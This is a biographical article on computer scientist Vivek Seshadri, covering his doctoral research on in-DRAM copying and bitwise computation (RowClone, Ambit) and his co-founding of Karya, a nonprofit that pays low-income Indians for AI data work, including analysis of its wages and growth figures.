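# Vivek Seshadri: from memory-chip research at Carnegie Mellon to co-founding Karya

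## Education and doctoral research on computer memory

Vivek Seshadri is an Indian computer scientist who has worked on the design of computer memory and, later, on paid digital work for people on low incomes. After a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, Seshadri joined Microsoft Research India and helped start the research project there that became Karya, an organisation that pays low-income Indians to produce and check data for AI systems. Engineers still build on Seshadri's memory research, which is best known for a way to make memory chips compute using mostly the circuits they already contain.

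Seshadri earned a bachelor's degree at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Madras, then a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon under Todd Mowry and Onur Mutlu, who also co-chaired the thesis committee. The thesis, *Simple DRAM and Virtual Memory Abstractions to Enable Highly Efficient Memory Subsystems*, is dated April 2016. Most of its chapters grew out of papers Seshadri had written with Mowry, Mutlu, Phillip Gibbons, Michael Kozuch and others. In the acknowledgements, Seshadri credits Donghyuk Lee and Yoongu Kim with "teaching me everything I know about DRAM", the standard main memory of computers.

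### Four sizes of data

The thesis starts from what Seshadri called "the curse of multiple granularities", a mismatch between the sizes of data that different parts of a computer handle. A program usually reads or writes a word of 4 or 8 bytes. The processor's caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, store it in lines of 64 bytes, and the connection to main memory transfers data in the same size. The operating system allocates memory in pages of 4 KB. Inside the memory chips, one command opens a row of about 8 KB.

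Copy-on-write, a common technique, illustrates this inefficiency. When a program needs a copy of a page, the operating system points both copies at the same physical page and delays the actual copying until a program changes one of them. Writing a single byte then makes the operating system find a free page, copy all 4 KB and redirect the program to the new page, although the other 4,095 bytes are unchanged. The copying itself is also wasteful because it moves 64 cache lines to the processor and 64 back, and the processor computes nothing with them.

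Seshadri's solution to the one-byte case was page overlays. An overlay is a small attachment to a page that holds only the cache lines that have changed. A string of 64 bits, one for each line in the page, marks which lines the processor should fetch from the overlay and which from the original page. Seshadri simulated 15 standard benchmark programs just after a "fork", the system call that duplicates a running process. Compared with copy-on-write, overlays cut the additional memory by 53% and improved performance by 15% on average. Ordinary copying could be faster when a program soon rewrote every line of a page, because copying fetched all the lines at once.

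Overlays avoid needless copying, but they don't help when a program needs the whole page copied. For that case, Seshadri turned to the memory chip itself.

### How a DRAM chip reads a bit

DRAM stores each bit in a cell, as charge in a tiny capacitor that is full for 1 and empty for 0. A transistor connects the capacitor to a wire called the bitline, and a second wire, the wordline, switches the transistor on and off. A sense amplifier at the end of the bitline turns the cell's faint charge into a clear 0 or 1. Because a sense amplifier takes up about a hundred times the area of a cell, manufacturers make a column of 512 or 1,024 cells share one. Each wordline crosses the bitlines and controls a whole row of cells. A block of rows that share a set of sense amplifiers is a subarray, and many subarrays make up a bank, a section of the chip that works largely on its own.

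Reading takes four steps:

1. The chip "precharges" the bitline to half the supply voltage.
2. An "activate" command raises one wordline. Charge flows between each cell in the row and its bitline, and the bitline's voltage moves slightly above or below the halfway mark.
3. The sense amplifiers switch on. Each contains two inverters wired in a loop, which push the small deviation all the way to the supply voltage or to zero. The cell is still connected, so this also restores its charge.
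4. The processor reads the part of the row that it wants, and the chip precharges again for the next access.

In this cycle, the amplifier's final state depends only on the direction in which the bitline moved. Once the amplifier has settled, a newly connected cell is too weak to change its state and takes on the amplifier's value instead.

### RowClone: copying inside the chip

RowClone, which Seshadri and colleagues published in 2013, copies a row of data without sending it off the memory chip. The memory controller activates the source row, which fills the sense amplifiers with its data. The controller then activates the destination row without precharging in between. Because each cell's charge is too weak to change the amplifiers' state, the amplifiers overwrite every cell in the destination row.

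The design required a small hardware change. The DRAM standard did not define the result of a second activation, and some manufacturers' chips ignored the second command. Seshadri proposed that the chip accept it whenever both rows are in the same subarray, which requires little more than comparing addresses. For rows in different banks, the thesis describes a slower method that transfers one cache line at a time over the chip's internal wiring. Rows in different subarrays of the same bank require two such transfers, through a temporary row in another bank.

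Seshadri calculated the cost of copying 4 KB from the timing rules of DDR3-1066, a memory standard of the time, and from published energy models:

| Method | Time | Memory energy |
|---|---|---|
| Through the processor | 1,046 ns | 3.6 µJ |
| RowClone, same subarray | 90 ns | 0.04 µJ |
| RowClone, different banks | 540 ns | 1.1 µJ |
| RowClone, different subarrays of one bank | 1,050 ns | 2.5 µJ |

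The quick method is nearly 12 times as fast as the ordinary one and uses about 1/74 of the energy. (A later paper gives its time as 80 ns.) As the last row of the table shows, the time saving vanishes if the operating system puts the two pages in the wrong subarrays of a bank. In his thesis, Seshadri therefore asks memory makers to tell the operating system which addresses share a subarray.

Whole programs gained less than single copies. In simulation, a test program built around fork ran up to 2.2 times as fast. Seshadri also simulated six programs that copy or clear a lot of memory, and three of them became slightly slower. These programs used pages immediately after the operating system had cleared them inside the memory chip, so the processor had to fetch the zeros from main memory. Seshadri fixed this by also placing lines of zeros in the cache when pages were cleared, and all six programs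 then sped up, by between 4% and 66%.

### Buddy RAM, later Ambit: logic inside the chip

The thesis's most ambitious chapter moves from copying data to computing on it. It covers bulk bitwise operations, which apply logical operations such as AND, OR or NOT to very long strings of bits at once. Databases use them heavily. For example, a website might keep one bit per user for "logged in this week" and another for "pays for the service", and an AND of the two strings finds the paying users who logged in. The logic is trivial for a processor, so most of the time is spent moving the strings in and out of memory.

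Seshadri named the mechanism Buddy RAM in the thesis. A fuller version appeared in 2017 under the name Ambit, and Seshadri and Mutlu describe it at length in *In-DRAM Bulk Bitwise Execution Engine* (2019). They call the general approach "processing using memory", which means computing with the existing electrical behaviour of memory cells, without adding a processor beside them.

The trick is to activate three rows at the same moment, so that three cells share their charge with one bitline. Let each cell have capacitance Cc and the bitline capacitance Cb, let V be the supply voltage, and let k of the three cells be full. Before the connection, the cells hold a charge of k·Cc·V and the bitline holds Cb·V/2. Afterwards the same total charge spreads over a capacitance of 3Cc + Cb, so the bitline settles at

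(k·Cc·V + Cb·V/2) / (3Cc + Cb).

Subtracting the starting voltage, V/2, gives the shift:

(2k − 3)·Cc / (6Cc + 2Cb) × V.

Only the factor 2k − 3 can change sign. It is negative when no cell or one cell is full, and positive when two or three are. The sense amplifier therefore settles on the majority value of the three cells. A majority vote becomes more familiar logic once one of the voters, C, has a fixed value:

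| A | B | Majority with C = 0 (A AND B) | Majority with C = 1 (A OR B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Activating three rows of a program's data directly would cause trouble. The amplifiers write the result back into all three rows, which destroys the inputs. Cells leak charge over time, and a half-empty cell could spoil the vote. The chip would also need to receive and decode three addresses at once. Ambit deals with all of this by reserving a few rows in each subarray for computation. To AND row A with row B, the controller:

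1. copies A into the first reserved row;
2. copies B into the second;
3. copies a permanent row of zeros into the third (a row of ones would give OR);
4. activates the three reserved rows together, using one special address that stands for all of them;
5. activates the destination row, which takes on the result.

RowClone does the copying, and without it the method would lose its advantage. Copying also recharges the reserved cells just before the majority operation, so almost no charge has time to leak.

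NOT relies on the two ends of a sense amplifier, which always hold opposite values once the amplifier settles. Seshadri added a row of dual-contact cells, each with two transistors instead of one so that it can connect to either end. The controller activates the source row and then connects the dual-contact cell to the opposite end, which fills the cell with the inverse of the data. An ordinary RowClone copy then moves the inverse to its destination. AND and NOT together are enough to build every other logical operation, including XOR. Seshadri and Mutlu estimated that the added hardware would take up less than 1% of the chip's area in total.

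### How well Ambit performed, and against what

No Ambit chip existed to test, so the evidence came from models. One risk was that small manufacturing differences between components would make the vote fail. When three cells split two to one, they shift the bitline's voltage less than a single cell does. If the bitline had four times the capacitance of a cell, the shift would fall from 10% of the supply voltage to about 7%. In circuit simulations by Seshadri and Mutlu, the operation worked even when every component was off by up to 6% in the worst possible direction. They then varied the components at random, with 100,000 trials at each level. No trial failed at 5% variation, 0.29% failed at 10%, and 6.01% failed at 15%.

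The two authors judged this reliable. The 10% figure deserves some caution, though, because an 8 KB row has about 65,000 bitlines, and a 0.29% failure rate on each would leave about 190 wrong bits in every result. Manufacturers would have to find the weak cells in testing and replace them with spares, as they already do for ordinary faults. They could still sell a chip as normal memory if it failed only the three-row test.

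On 32 MB strings, Ambit with eight memory banks had on average 44.9 times the throughput of a four-core Intel Skylake processor and 32.0 times that of an NVIDIA GeForce GTX 745 graphics card. Ambit's throughput follows from its command timings. An AND takes four command sequences of 49 ns each, so one bank delivers an 8 KB result every 196 ns, or about 39 GB per second. The Skylake processes 5.8 GB per second once the data no longer fits in its caches, according to the thesis.

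These multiples depend as much on the baselines as on Ambit. Both products used DDR3 memory, and its bandwidth limited their performance. Against the Hybrid Memory Cube, which stacks memory on a layer of logic and has far more bandwidth, Ambit's lead shrank to 2.4 times. A stacked version of Ambit raised the lead to 9.7 times. The energy savings of 25 to 60 times cover only the memory and its connection, not the processor.

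Seshadri and Mutlu also simulated complete tasks. Queries on a database index of user activity ran 6 times as fast on average. Scans of a database column ran 7 times as fast on average, ranging from 1.8 to 11.8 times. The speedups were smaller when the processor spent much of its time counting the 1s in the result, which Ambit cannot do.

### Two supporting designs

The thesis's other two mechanisms deal with the traffic between memory and processor. Gather-Scatter DRAM is for programs that need one small item from each of many records, such as a single column of a database table. Ordinary memory delivers a whole 64-byte line for each 8-byte value. A memory module spreads each line over several chips, and Seshadri rearranged the data so that the needed values fall on different chips. Each chip uses a short code sent with the read command to select which part of its row to supply, so one read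 collects eight useful values. In simulation, the method ran analytical queries twice as fast as row-by-row storage and transactions three times as fast as column-by-column storage. It works only when the values are evenly spaced and the spacing is a power of two.

The Dirty-Block Index solves a problem that RowClone and Ambit create. The processor's cache may hold newer data than main memory, in which case an operation inside the memory chip would use stale values. The controller must first write every changed, or "dirty", cache line back to memory. A conventional cache might need 128 look-ups to find the dirty lines of a single memory row. Seshadri moved the markers that identify dirty lines into a separate table, grouped by row, where one look-up finds them all. On its own, the index also raised performance in simulated eight-core systems by 31% over a conventional cache and by 6% over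 the best earlier technique.

### Tests on unmodified chips

Seshadri's designs assumed that manufacturers would alter their chips, but later experiments found that chips already on sale can do much of the same work. *PuDHammer* (2025) describes how researchers achieve this by deliberately sending commands closer together than the manufacturer's timing rules allow. The leading explanation is that, if the next address arrives early enough, the circuit that selects rows switches on the new row before it has switched off the old one, so several rows are active together.

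The operations now go beyond the original proposal. *Memory-Centric Computing* (2025) reports NOT, NAND and NOR on unmodified chips, which have no dual-contact cells, along with AND and OR on up to 16 inputs at a time. The same chips can copy one row into as many as 31 others at once.

Researchers have also used tied votes to generate random numbers, which cryptography needs. When an even number of rows is half full and half empty, the bitline does not move, and electrical noise settles the result. The survey *Memory-Centric Computing* (2024) cites a rate of 3.44 gigabits per second from each memory channel with four rows, and 25% more with eight. *In-DRAM True Random Number Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation* (2025) is a full study of the method on real chips. *In-DRAM Signature Generation Using Simultaneous Multiple-Row Activation* (June 2026) extended the approach to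 generating signatures.

Seshadri and Mutlu identified error correction as the hardest obstacle to turning the laboratory demonstration into a product. Error-correcting memory stores check bits alongside the data, but an operation inside the chip changes the data without passing it through the memory controller. The check bits would still match the data only under a code that AND, OR and NOT operations preserve. The only such code they knew of stores three copies of every bit, and they left finding one that needs less storage as an open problem. Many memory controllers also scramble data before storing it, and an AND of two scrambled strings does not give the scrambled form of the correct result. In addition, software must place the inputs in the same subarray.

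Running chips outside their timing rules raises further doubts about reliability, which much of the newest work examines. *PuDHammer* examines whether activating several rows disturbs the data stored in neighbouring rows, a known weakness of DRAM even in normal use. *PuDGhost* (2026) investigates corrupted results in DDR4 chips, the generation after the DDR3 memory in Seshadri's thesis. The researchers first had to work out each chip's hidden layout. They found the edges of the subarrays by copying one row to another inside the chip, which works only when both rows are in the same subarray.

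## Project Karya at Microsoft Research India

Seshadri began the doctorate intending to return to India and become a professor, perhaps at an IIT or the Indian Institute of Science. After finishing in 2016, Seshadri had to decide whether to leave the United States and whether to leave memory research. A friend who had visited Microsoft Research India, a laboratory in Bengaluru, introduced Seshadri to it. Seshadri then visited, and conversations with Bill Thies and other researchers there settled both questions. In a Microsoft Research podcast (2020), about three years after the move, Seshadri recalled being impressed by the researchers' work and wanting to work on similar problems that "directly impact people".

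Seshadri continued to research computer systems. The CSAuthors bibliography *Vivek Seshadri* lists a 2019 paper that applied page overlays from Seshadri's thesis to transactional memory, a way for parallel parts of a program to share data safely. A 2020 paper proposed an alternative to conventional virtual memory. Seshadri also co-wrote papers on training neural networks across many machines, fitting machine learning into a few kilobytes of memory, and gesture controls for people who use white canes.

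### Who started the project, and when

Some of the research behind Project Karya predates Seshadri's arrival. In 2010 Thies worked with Khanna, Ratan and colleagues on *Evaluating and Improving the Usability of Mechanical Turk for Low-Income Workers*. They studied what stopped Indians with basic digital skills from completing simple tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, and designed new interfaces for them. The site is an online marketplace for microtasks, which are pieces of data work small enough to finish in seconds or minutes. In *Paid Crowdsourcing as a Vehicle for Global Development*, Thies, Ratan and Davis observed that most people who did microtasks came from fairly well-off backgrounds, and set out a research agenda for reaching poorer workers. Thies counts the Mechanical Turk work among Karya's foundations in *impact initatives*, a page about projects that grew out of research.

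The best-supported start date is 2017. The underlying record of the official project page, Microsoft Research's *Digital Labor* (2020), lists a start date of 1 July 2017. Microsoft Research (2017) scheduled a talk on "Karya, dignified work for masses" by Colin Scott for a workshop that October. Microsoft's later feature, *Village by village, creating the building blocks for AI tools*, also gives 2017.

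Other dates given for Karya's start probably refer to other events. Thies dates Karya to 2019, the year of the first paper. The 2016 date may come from the career of Manu Chopra, later Karya's chief executive. According to NDTV, Chopra was a research intern at Microsoft in 2016 and returned as a research fellow in 2018. If Karya began in 2016, it probably began without Seshadri, who said he moved to the lab about three years before March 2020.

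Chopra gives a slightly different chronology in The Better India's *The Startup Helping Indians Reap the Benefits of AI*, saying that he came to Bengaluru in 2017 and met Seshadri, "my manager there", and that the two came up with the idea for Karya at the lab. That account leaves out Scott, a postdoctoral researcher who was presenting the project within months of its official start. The full title of Scott's talk, in *Project Karya*, also included "People Powered Bulk Data Networking", which resembles the project's later method of carrying data to and from villages by hand. Scott may therefore have played a larger part in the early design than the founders' story suggests.

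### The barriers

"Karya" means "work" in several Indian languages. Seshadri expected demand for digital work to grow because companies needed data to train speech and language systems and the Indian government wanted to digitise huge numbers of handwritten records. The project aimed to bring some of this work to villagers who otherwise depended on physical labour.

In the Microsoft Research podcast, Seshadri described three barriers on the workers' side. Most crowdsourcing sites gave tasks and instructions only in English. They also assumed a worker had a computer and a constant internet connection. Finally, paid digital work was unknown in the villages. When the researchers first offered money for completing tasks on a phone, people did not believe them until the payments came. The government already ran a site where anyone in India could digitise text, but it needed an internet connection,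 and Seshadri thought nobody in a village would have heard of it.

When the team asked potential clients whether they would send work to rural people, one of the clients' first questions was whether they could trust the quality.

### The typing study

The project's first paper, *Exploring Crowdsourced Work in Low-Resource Settings* (2019), tested that doubt. It was presented at CHI, a major conference on how people use computers. The first five authors, Chopra, Medhi Thies, Joyojeet Pal, Scott and Thies, are listed alphabetically. Seshadri is listed last, a position that often goes to the senior researcher.

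The team built an Android app that showed a picture of a handwritten Hindi or Marathi word and asked the worker to type it. Each participant had thousands of words to type in two weeks. Most people could read the words easily, but typing in the script was new to them. Villagers who messaged each other on WhatsApp spelled their own language in English letters, with no fixed system, which was unsuitable for official records. The researchers gave participants Swarachakra, a keyboard for Indian scripts from IIT Bombay, and they soon learned to use it. Seshadri said participants typically earned about 3,000 rupees in the project's two-week studies.

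The team gave the same words to a professional transcription firm. In the paper's abstract, Chopra and colleagues concluded that a crowdsourcing platform with these workers "performs comparably" to the firm. But Seshadri later told the podcast that the villagers "outperformed" it, and a 2020 paper from the project described higher accuracy at a similar cost.

The more modest wording is safer because the comparison involved a single firm, which Seshadri called "a black box", and the researchers could only guess why its results were poor. Seshadri also specified that the villagers had done better "in a crowdsource setting". Crowdsourcing systems often give the same item to several people and combine their answers, so the result can be more accurate than a typical individual's work.

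Seshadri suggested that the villagers worked carefully because the money mattered to them, so they feared losing it through mistakes, and because they enjoyed the work. Both motives might weaken over time. The study showed that people new to digital work could do one simple task well for two weeks, which answered the buyers' first objection. It could not show whether quality would last after the novelty wore off, whether people would do as well on harder tasks, or whether buyers would supply enough work.

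### A task's journey to a village and back

In the typing study, the phones stored all finished work until the researchers came back to collect it. A permanent service needed another way to move data, because two of the first three places the team worked had no internet connection.

An ordinary crowdsourcing platform has two parts, a central server and an app or website that communicates with it directly. Project Karya added a third between them, the Karya Box, a small portable server that the team sets up in the village. A task that asks someone to read a sentence aloud would travel like this:

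1. A client submits the sentence to the main server, which runs in the cloud.
2. The next time the box has an internet connection, it downloads the sentence along with the village's other new tasks.
3. A worker's phone joins the box's own Wi-Fi network and fetches the task.
4. The worker records the sentence, and the phone sends the recording to the box over the same network.
5. Someone who already travels to a nearby town for work takes the box along, perhaps once a day or once a week. When it connects, it uploads the recordings and collects new tasks.

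The drawback of this arrangement is that a client might wait a week for a recording, and correcting a mistake in the instructions could take as long.

The box proved useful even in a village with a good connection. Shortly before the podcast, the team installed one there, expecting it to stay in regular contact with the main server. An internet shutdown cut the village off for the first week, but the system kept working because workers' phones only needed to connect to the box.

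Microsoft later released the software as open source. Its documentation, *Crowdsourcing Toolkit for Low-resource Communities*, describes running the box on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card, with a 4G dongle, though the published code needed small changes to work this way. Where connections were good, the box software could run in the cloud, with no device in the village. Microsoft names Seshadri first among five contributors to the initial code.

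### From typing to speech

While building the platform, the team found that labelled speech data (recordings paired with their transcripts) was needed more urgently than typed records. Kalika Bali, a researcher at the same lab, was working on Ellora, a project to create voice technology for all of India's languages, and the shortage of this data was the main obstacle. Most Indian languages are low-resource, with little recorded speech or digital text for training AI.

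*Crowdsourcing Speech Data for Low-Resource Languages from Low-Income Workers* (Abraham, Goel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether poor workers could supply such data. Bali, Chopra and Seshadri were among the ten authors, who are listed alphabetically by first name, so the order does not show who contributed most. The study used Marathi. The language has 83 million speakers, but one of the leading open collections of Indian speech held only 168 hours of it.

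The researchers recruited three groups of 12 people. The first lived in Amale, a tribal village with no mobile signal, and the second in a slum in the city of Kolhapur where most families had a member with leprosy. The third group were engineering students in Mumbai, the kind of people who usually record speech for research in India. Nobody in the first two groups owned a smartphone, and the oldest participant was 83. The team lent them phones that cost less than $50, and earphones with a microphone.

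The app showed one sentence at a time, with buttons to record, listen and move on. The buttons were hand-drawn pictures, because Indrani Medhi Thies, a co-author of the typing study, had reported that people with limited literacy understand drawings better than photographs or icons. Training consisted of a short video and, in Amale, an hour of help. The researchers then left for two weeks. As in the typing study, the phones stored everything until the researchers returned.

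Each participant received one rupee per sentence for a set of 3,000 sentences, or about $45. The state's minimum wage for two weeks of eight-hour days was slightly lower, at 2,814 rupees. Across all 36 participants, wages averaged about 990 rupees ($15) per hour of finished speech, excluding the cost of phones, earphones and the researchers' time.

### How good the recordings were

No good Marathi speech recogniser existed to check the recordings, so Abraham and colleagues adapted one trained on Hindi, a related language with similar sounds. They used it to transcribe each recording, then compared the transcript with the sentence on the screen. They counted a recording as "aligned" if the two matched closely enough. They ran this check on a held-back set of recordings, trained the recogniser further on the rest, and repeated the check.

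| Group | Hours recorded | Aligned before training | Aligned after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 30.6 | 67.6% | 71.2% |
| Rural poor | 34.8 | 63.9% | 81.7% |
| Urban poor | 43.9 | 65.1% | 76.9% |
| All | 109.3 | 65.5% | 76.4% |

The recogniser was slightly less accurate for the poorer groups than for the students before retraining, and more accurate for them afterwards. Abraham and colleagues took the large rural gain as a sign that the original recogniser had been trained on too little speech of that kind, which supports their case for recording a wider range of people. The overall gain may overstate the value of the data, though, because all participants read from the same 3,000 sentences, and the retrained recogniser had probably been trained on other readers' recordings of most of the test sentences.

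When the researchers listened to half an hour of audio rejected by the first check, they found nothing wrong with 24% of the clips. Mispronounced or misunderstood words accounted for 19%, and stuttering, pauses and murmuring for 15%. After the retraining, they examined about 30 rejected clips from each group. Excluding the clips that were correct, their figures imply that roughly 18% of the students' recordings had a real fault, compared with 15% for the rural group and 16% for the urban poor. These figures suggest that the three groups did work of similar quality. The samples are small, but they are better evidence of this than the alignment scores. The students had the most trouble with background noise, while the rural group stumbled over words more often.

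Abraham and colleagues state that all 36 participants recorded all 3,000 sentences, which would make 108,000 recordings, but their paper's table lists 92,471. The rural group accounts for most of the shortfall, with 26,593 recordings instead of the expected 36,000.

Nearly all the students called the work boring, a word the researchers never heard from the other two groups. The sentences came from children's stories, and in Amale, where people had no books or newspapers, the stories were a large part of the appeal. One woman there used to read the scraps of newspaper that traders wrapped samosas in. Neighbours sat together and took turns recording, though the researchers had expected people to record alone because the task required quiet. Younger relatives helped older ones with the phones. Many were proud that English-speaking outsiders valued their language.

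Larger collections followed. In Soda, a village in Rajasthan, 98 people each read 30 stories for a Hindi dataset that Microsoft Research dates to April 2021. This produced 426,873 recordings. In October 2021 the lab and the company Navana Tech released 1,648 hours of speech in Odia, the main language of Odisha state. That was about 15 times as much speech as the Marathi study gathered. The Odia release covered four dialects and included a basic speech recogniser.

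### A supplement to other income

Seshadri saw benefits beyond the data. Some women whose families did not usually let them leave the house earned money for the first time, and people with physical disabilities could take part. In one study, participants went through the tasks again to read the stories to their children or neighbours.

Even so, Seshadri warned in the Microsoft Research podcast against thinking of digital gig work as "a sustainable source of livelihood". As with taxi and delivery apps, each new worker leaves less work for everyone else. The tasks were easier than farm labour and paid more, so villagers could easily mistake them for a full-time job. Seshadri thought the project had to warn them in advance. At the end of the two-week studies, participants asked when the researchers would come back. Seshadri found their enthusiasm "both encouraging and scary", because the team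 did not yet have a steady supply of work to offer.

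## The spin-out: how Karya became an independent organisation

Chopra and Seshadri needed paying clients to turn the research project into regular work for villagers. Chopra also objected to how the existing data industry divided its money. According to TIME, he visited a data company in Mumbai in 2017 and met about 30 men who earned $0.40 an hour producing data worth at least ten times as much.

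In 2021, according to TIME, Chopra and Seshadri left their jobs with a grant from Microsoft Research and made Karya an independent nonprofit. Microsoft holds no equity in it. Chopra said they chose a nonprofit because the industry's wages are a market failure, which "you can't solve" in the market.

### Three founding dates

Published accounts date Karya's founding to 2017, 2021 or 2022, and some give two of these years. *Leveraging AI for Linguistic Inclusivity* (2025), a profile by NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, describes Karya as "founded in 2017" and "officially launched in 2021". NDTV dates the launch to 2021 and the founding to 2022. Chopra gave a more exact date in *A conversation with Manu Chopra of Karya* (Samarthya-Howard, 2025): "In November 2022, we spun out Karya."

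These dates probably mark separate steps:

| Date | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Start of the research project at Microsoft |
| 2021 | Public launch under the founders' own direction |
| 2022 | Legal registration of the Indian nonprofit |
| November 2022 | Start of full independence from Microsoft |

The evidence is strongest for the registration. The *Karya Foundation* page on Give, an Indian donation site, lists the company number U85300KA2022NPL165671, which includes the year of incorporation (2022) and the code for a nonprofit company (NPL).

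Other details suggest that the separation from Microsoft took until late 2022. Chopra told Samarthya-Howard that the Gates Foundation gave Karya $2.1 million 14 days after it started, and TIME dates the start of the Gates project to February 2023. Together, these accounts fit a start in November 2022 far better than one in 2021. In *Bringing Work Home*, Ho, Jalota and Karandikar (2024) thank Thies and Seshadri "at Microsoft Research" for supporting a trial that began in April 2022. Analytics India Magazine's *Turning Rural India into Data Mining Hubs* dates the end of Microsoft's involvement to 2020, which is hard to reconcile with either start date.

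### The three founders

Chopra, who had studied computer science at Stanford, became chief executive, and Seshadri became chief technology officer. At Microsoft, Seshadri had been Chopra's manager.

The third co-founder, Safiya Husain, is chief impact officer. According to the Skoll Foundation, Husain trained in evaluation research and led research and evaluation at STiR Education, an education nonprofit. According to TIME, Husain joined the other two for the spin-out in 2021, but Chopra said in March 2025 that Husain had joined two and a half years earlier, or around September 2022. The later date would explain why some profiles, including one by the DRK Foundation, a funder of Karya, name only Chopra and Seshadri as founders.

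### A nonprofit that owns a company

Karya calls itself a nonprofit, but Microsoft describes it as an "impact-focused startup", and Ho (2022) calls it a "spinoff company" in *Bringing Work Home*, the public registration of the same trial. Each description fits part of Karya, which consists of three legal entities. As TIME explained in 2023, a nonprofit registered in the United States controls two organisations in India, a nonprofit and a for-profit company. After paying workers, the company must by law donate any profit to the Indian nonprofit, which reinvests it. The Borgen Project identifies the recipient as the Karya Foundation, the body registered in 2022. Husain is the foundation's chief executive, according to Give.

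Chopra said Karya adopted this arrangement because Indian rules bar nonprofits from earning more than 20% of their income from the market. Karya's data sales would exceed that limit, and its grants were too small to replace them. The founders cannot collect the company's profits, so they have less to gain from cutting wages to win a contract.

Chopra told Samarthya-Howard that about $75 of every $100 a client pays goes to workers and $25 covers costs, so that Karya breaks even on each project. Whether it does depends on which costs he counted. In 2023, grants paid the salaries of all 24 full-time employees, so clients were not covering the whole cost of running the organisation.

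The Gates Foundation was the first and largest donor. Karya's *Collecting and annotating a corpora of 500,000 text sentences* (2023) describes the project the foundation funded, which collected sentences in five Indian languages, largely from women, to find and reduce gender bias in AI. Chopra called this the only time a philanthropic organisation had paid for the work itself. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave $1 million in 2024 to train workers in AI skills. Clients in 2023 included Microsoft, MIT and Stanford. Karya's annual report, *End of The Year 2025* (2025), also lists Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Indian government among the organisations it worked with.

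### From a client's order to a worker's pay

A project that TIME visited in 2023 shows how the model works. An Indian health charity wanted a speech system that could answer questions about tuberculosis in Kannada, the main language of Karnataka state, and needed recordings in ten dialects. Nitin Jerath, Karya's head of design, explained in *Workers in rural India are receiving 20 times their minimum wage* (Baliga, 2023) that Karya breaks such an order into microtasks. In this project, each task was to read a short text aloud.

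In an early pilot, Karya's team posted an offer to a village WhatsApp group in the middle of the day. The first hundred people to sign up were all men, most of them with the same surname and from a dominant caste, because they had phones with them at that hour and told their relatives. Karya now finds workers through local charities, which give access codes to people who meet income and diversity requirements. Chopra said the codes help keep the share of women at 60% or more.

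According to Analytics India Magazine, software first checks each recording a worker submits for missing speech and other audio faults, and then a person validates it. If the client wants transcripts, someone else divides the speech into segments and types it out word for word. Karya checks the result once more before delivering the files.

One reader in the tuberculosis project, a teacher named Chandrika, earned 2,570 rupees ($31.30) for about six hours of reading. The money arrived within hours, and a 50% bonus was due once validators confirmed the recordings were accurate. Each worker could do 1,287 tasks, so the basic rate was about two rupees a task. With the bonus, the whole project paid each person just under $50.

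Chandrika's basic pay matches the $5 an hour that Karya advertises as its minimum, nearly 20 times India's minimum wage. But Ho and colleagues recorded much lower pay only months earlier. Women in their trial received up to one rupee a task, the rate Karya set for all its workers on those tasks. An average participant could attempt 1,000 tasks in about eight hours, which comes to at most 125 rupees, or roughly $1.50, an hour. The researchers found this similar to the wages that Indian job sites advertised for data annotators. Some of the trial's tasks took more concentration than plain reading, and Karya may have raised its rates after the work ended in January 2023, but the $5 minimum did not hold throughout Karya's first years.

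Skilled work pays more. NDTV reported $10 an hour for subtitling and up to $25 for the most technical tasks.

### Payment when data are resold

Karya licenses most datasets non-exclusively, so it can sell the same recordings again. In an example Chopra gave, Google buys a dataset for $100 and Microsoft later pays $100 for it too. The workers receive the entire second payment because the first has already covered Karya's costs. Karya divides the money according to the hours each person contributed. A buyer who wanted exclusive use might have to pay ten times as much to make up for the lost sales.

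The Karya Public License sets out the terms. Chopra says workers own the data "in principle". In practice, they get the income from resales, while Karya finds the buyers and makes the deals. By July 2023, Karya had paid $116,000 in royalties to about 4,000 workers, an average of $29 each. None of the workers TIME met on the tuberculosis project had received any royalties, because they had only just started.

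Workers cannot expect royalties from a dataset that anyone can download for free. This affects a large share of Karya's workers, because nearly 48,000 people contributed to Project Vaani, which collected Indian dialects until 2025 and whose data Karya's partners are releasing openly.

### The earnings cap

Karya told workers in 2023 that the job was temporary. Each could earn at most $1,500 through the app, roughly the average annual income in India, and then had to make way for someone else. Chopra acknowledged to TIME that none of Karya's 30,000 workers had reached the limit, and said a shortage of work was holding Karya back more than any shortage of people.

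Some workers have since earned more than the limit. Karya's 2025 report features Achat Wangsu, who checks data in Arunachal Pradesh and had earned $3,000, and in July 2026 its website featured Vamsi Priya of Andhra Pradesh, who had earned $2,762. Karya must therefore have dropped the cap, raised it or exempted some people. Its priorities have also changed. The cap was meant to move people on, but the website attributes the success of the top 1% of earners to continuous work and promotion to better-paid tasks.

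### Wages and workers

Karya's own figures show fast growth in the number of people on its platform, while average earnings have stayed very low:

| Date | Workers | Total wages | Wages per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | about 30,000 | nearly $800,000 | about $27 |
| January 2026 | 134,565 | $3.2 million | about $24 |
| July 2026 | over 200,000 | $4.42 million | about $22 |

The last column divides total wages by the number of workers. For the two later dates, Karya counts everyone it has "onboarded", meaning registered on the platform. That total can include people who never completed a task or stopped after one project. The average for people who completed work must be higher, but Karya's totals aren't enough to calculate by how much. An average of $22 over a worker's entire time with Karya is less than four and a half hours' pay at $5 an hour.

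Public statements have also given higher worker numbers than the records show. Chopra told Samarthya-Howard in March 2025 that Karya had brought work to over 100,000 people. According to the annual report, Karya started that year with just over 50,000 and passed 100,000 in May.

Karya reports that it paid 6.8 times as much in wages in 2025 as in 2024, but wages have not kept growing at that rate. The totals in the table imply that it paid about $1.2 million in the first half of 2026, slightly less than the $1.29 million it reported for January to July 2025.

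This slowdown puts Karya's 2030 targets in doubt. In 2023 Chopra hoped to reach 100 million people by then, and NITI Aayog later put the goal at seven million. Karya's plan, drawn up with Bridgespan, a consultancy for nonprofits, now sets targets in wages. Karya aims to pay workers in India $100 million, and for other organisations using its software to pay another $1 billion worldwide. Groups in Kenya and Ethiopia already use the software. To meet the Indian target, Karya would have to pay an average of about $21 million a year from mid-2026 to the end of 2030, nearly nine times its recent rate.

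### The claimed rise in income

Karya also reports that it raised workers' annual income by an average of 25.8% in the financial year 2025–26, and by 35% for women. It calculated the increase from the earlier income that workers reported in surveys.

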